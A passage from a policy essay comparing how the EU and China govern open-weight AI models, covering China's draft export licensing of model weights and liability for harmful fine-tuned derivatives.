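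The new framework has the same difficulty with control as the EU's Code. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state radio broadcaster's website 央广网, reports that the framework asks companies to build safety into every stage of a product's life, including its withdrawal. An official from the internet regulator's technical centre told the website that regular testing for hidden backdoors in open-source components was still lacking. That concern is about what Chinese companies use from others, which gets much less attention abroad than what they release.

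### The October export proposal

The draft of 16 October is the first published text that could restrict the release of Chinese weights. As Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains, companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a model, including its weights, if it meets any of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
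- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures.

The first condition is ten times the EU's threshold, and no released Chinese model had met it by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk. Four released since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, met the second, though ChinaTalk points out that a developer could avoid it by making a model slightly smaller. The third is vague. Its measures include how often people use a model and how efficiently its developer trained it, so a popular, efficiently trained model could qualify without being especially capable.

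Open releases would get two concessions. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, which would protect people who already use K3. New open-source releases could get automatic licences. Global Times quoted a ministry spokesperson as saying that companies could go ahead with such exports once they had registered them. If so, the government would know about a release in advance but wouldn't normally block it.

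Automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, and the draft would ban others outright, such as tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. A developer might argue that publishing a model puts it in the public domain and so removes the need for a licence. The ministry is unlikely to accept this argument, because it would make licences for open models pointless.

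Under the draft, a foreign customer could use a restricted model over the internet without any export taking place, but installing the same model on servers abroad would count as an export. The Straits Times reports that a Chinese company using its own overseas servers could qualify for an automatic licence. The rule would therefore favour Chinese hosts over competing American cloud companies.

Registration is already compulsory. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the law firm JT&N lists licensing model weights to foreign users among the activities a company must register, and says the duty also covers exports that were under way on 16 October. It is less certain that the duty covers posting weights for anyone to download. ChinaTalk notes that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases.

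The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (17 November) that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their newest models' offensive hacking abilities. These changes are weak evidence of government orders, even though they look like Webster's two signs. Alibaba had already kept its top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. No published rule required the reductions in hacking abilities, and the companies may have acted on their own worries, since Tencent's chief AI scientist said publicly that models would soon be able to do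 real harm.

### Who answers for a harmful derivative

Suppose a company fine-tunes Qwen, sells the result as a medical chatbot, and a patient dies after following its advice on a dose. The AI Act gives the family no right to compensation. Their best claim in the EU is probably under the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The family would have to show that the chatbot was defective and caused the death, but not that the company was careless.

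The company can't avoid liability by blaming a free component it chose to build on, and anyone who substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer. The insurer in the earlier example could therefore be fully liable for a harmful product even though it is thousands of times below the threshold for a model provider's duties.

A claim against Alibaba would be harder. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Alibaba charges nothing for the weights but hopes they will bring it cloud customers, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies. It is also uncertain whether a file of weights counts as software. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

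In China, responsibility also falls first on the company closest to the user. A 2023 regulation makes those who offer generative AI to the public responsible for the content it produces, and *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and SAC, 2025) sets out safety requirements for such services. The regulation doesn't cover developers who don't serve the public. In 2024, courts in Hangzhou held an image platform partly responsible for an add-on model that a user had trained to draw the television hero Ultraman, because the platform hadn't taken reasonable steps against infringement. That was a copyright case, but it suggests that a Chinese court may hold whoever hosts a derivative model partly responsible for it.

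The original developer's position is unsettled in China too. 玉淵譚天's *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見* (2026), a July commentary from a social media account of the state broadcaster, asks who should report serious incidents and govern derivative versions after a release. It proposes opening basic capabilities, opening some frontier ones to a limited extent, and controlling access to high-risk ones. Although the commentary isn't official policy, it shows state media defending open models against American criticism while still rejecting unconditional release.

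Neither the EU nor China has a good way to handle cases where an anonymous person removes a model's safeguards and a criminal uses the modified copy. The victim can sue the criminal, but only if someone finds him.

### Weights published abroad

The EU can demand documents from a foreign developer and fine it. Collecting the fine is difficult if the company has no office, customers or assets in Europe. An order to withdraw the model would work mainly on European hosts and companies. The Centre for Future Generations therefore wants Europe to prepare for harm from models it doesn't control, for example by monitoring AI incidents and sharing threat intelligence across borders. It also suggests protecting the specialised data needed to fine-tune a model for dangerous work, since that data may be easier to control than the models.

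China can keep a foreign model out of public services, and Hugging Face has been inaccessible from the mainland since 2023. But China has no more power than the EU over a copy of gpt-oss on someone's laptop. The surveillance Webster describes makes it harder to use such a copy for political organising, but would do less to stop a hacker, who doesn't need an audience.

Most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies, so the Chinese government can block a new model's release before anyone has downloaded it, a power Europe mostly lacks. Blocking a release would keep the model from European businesses as well as from criminals in Europe, and the EU would have no say in the decision.
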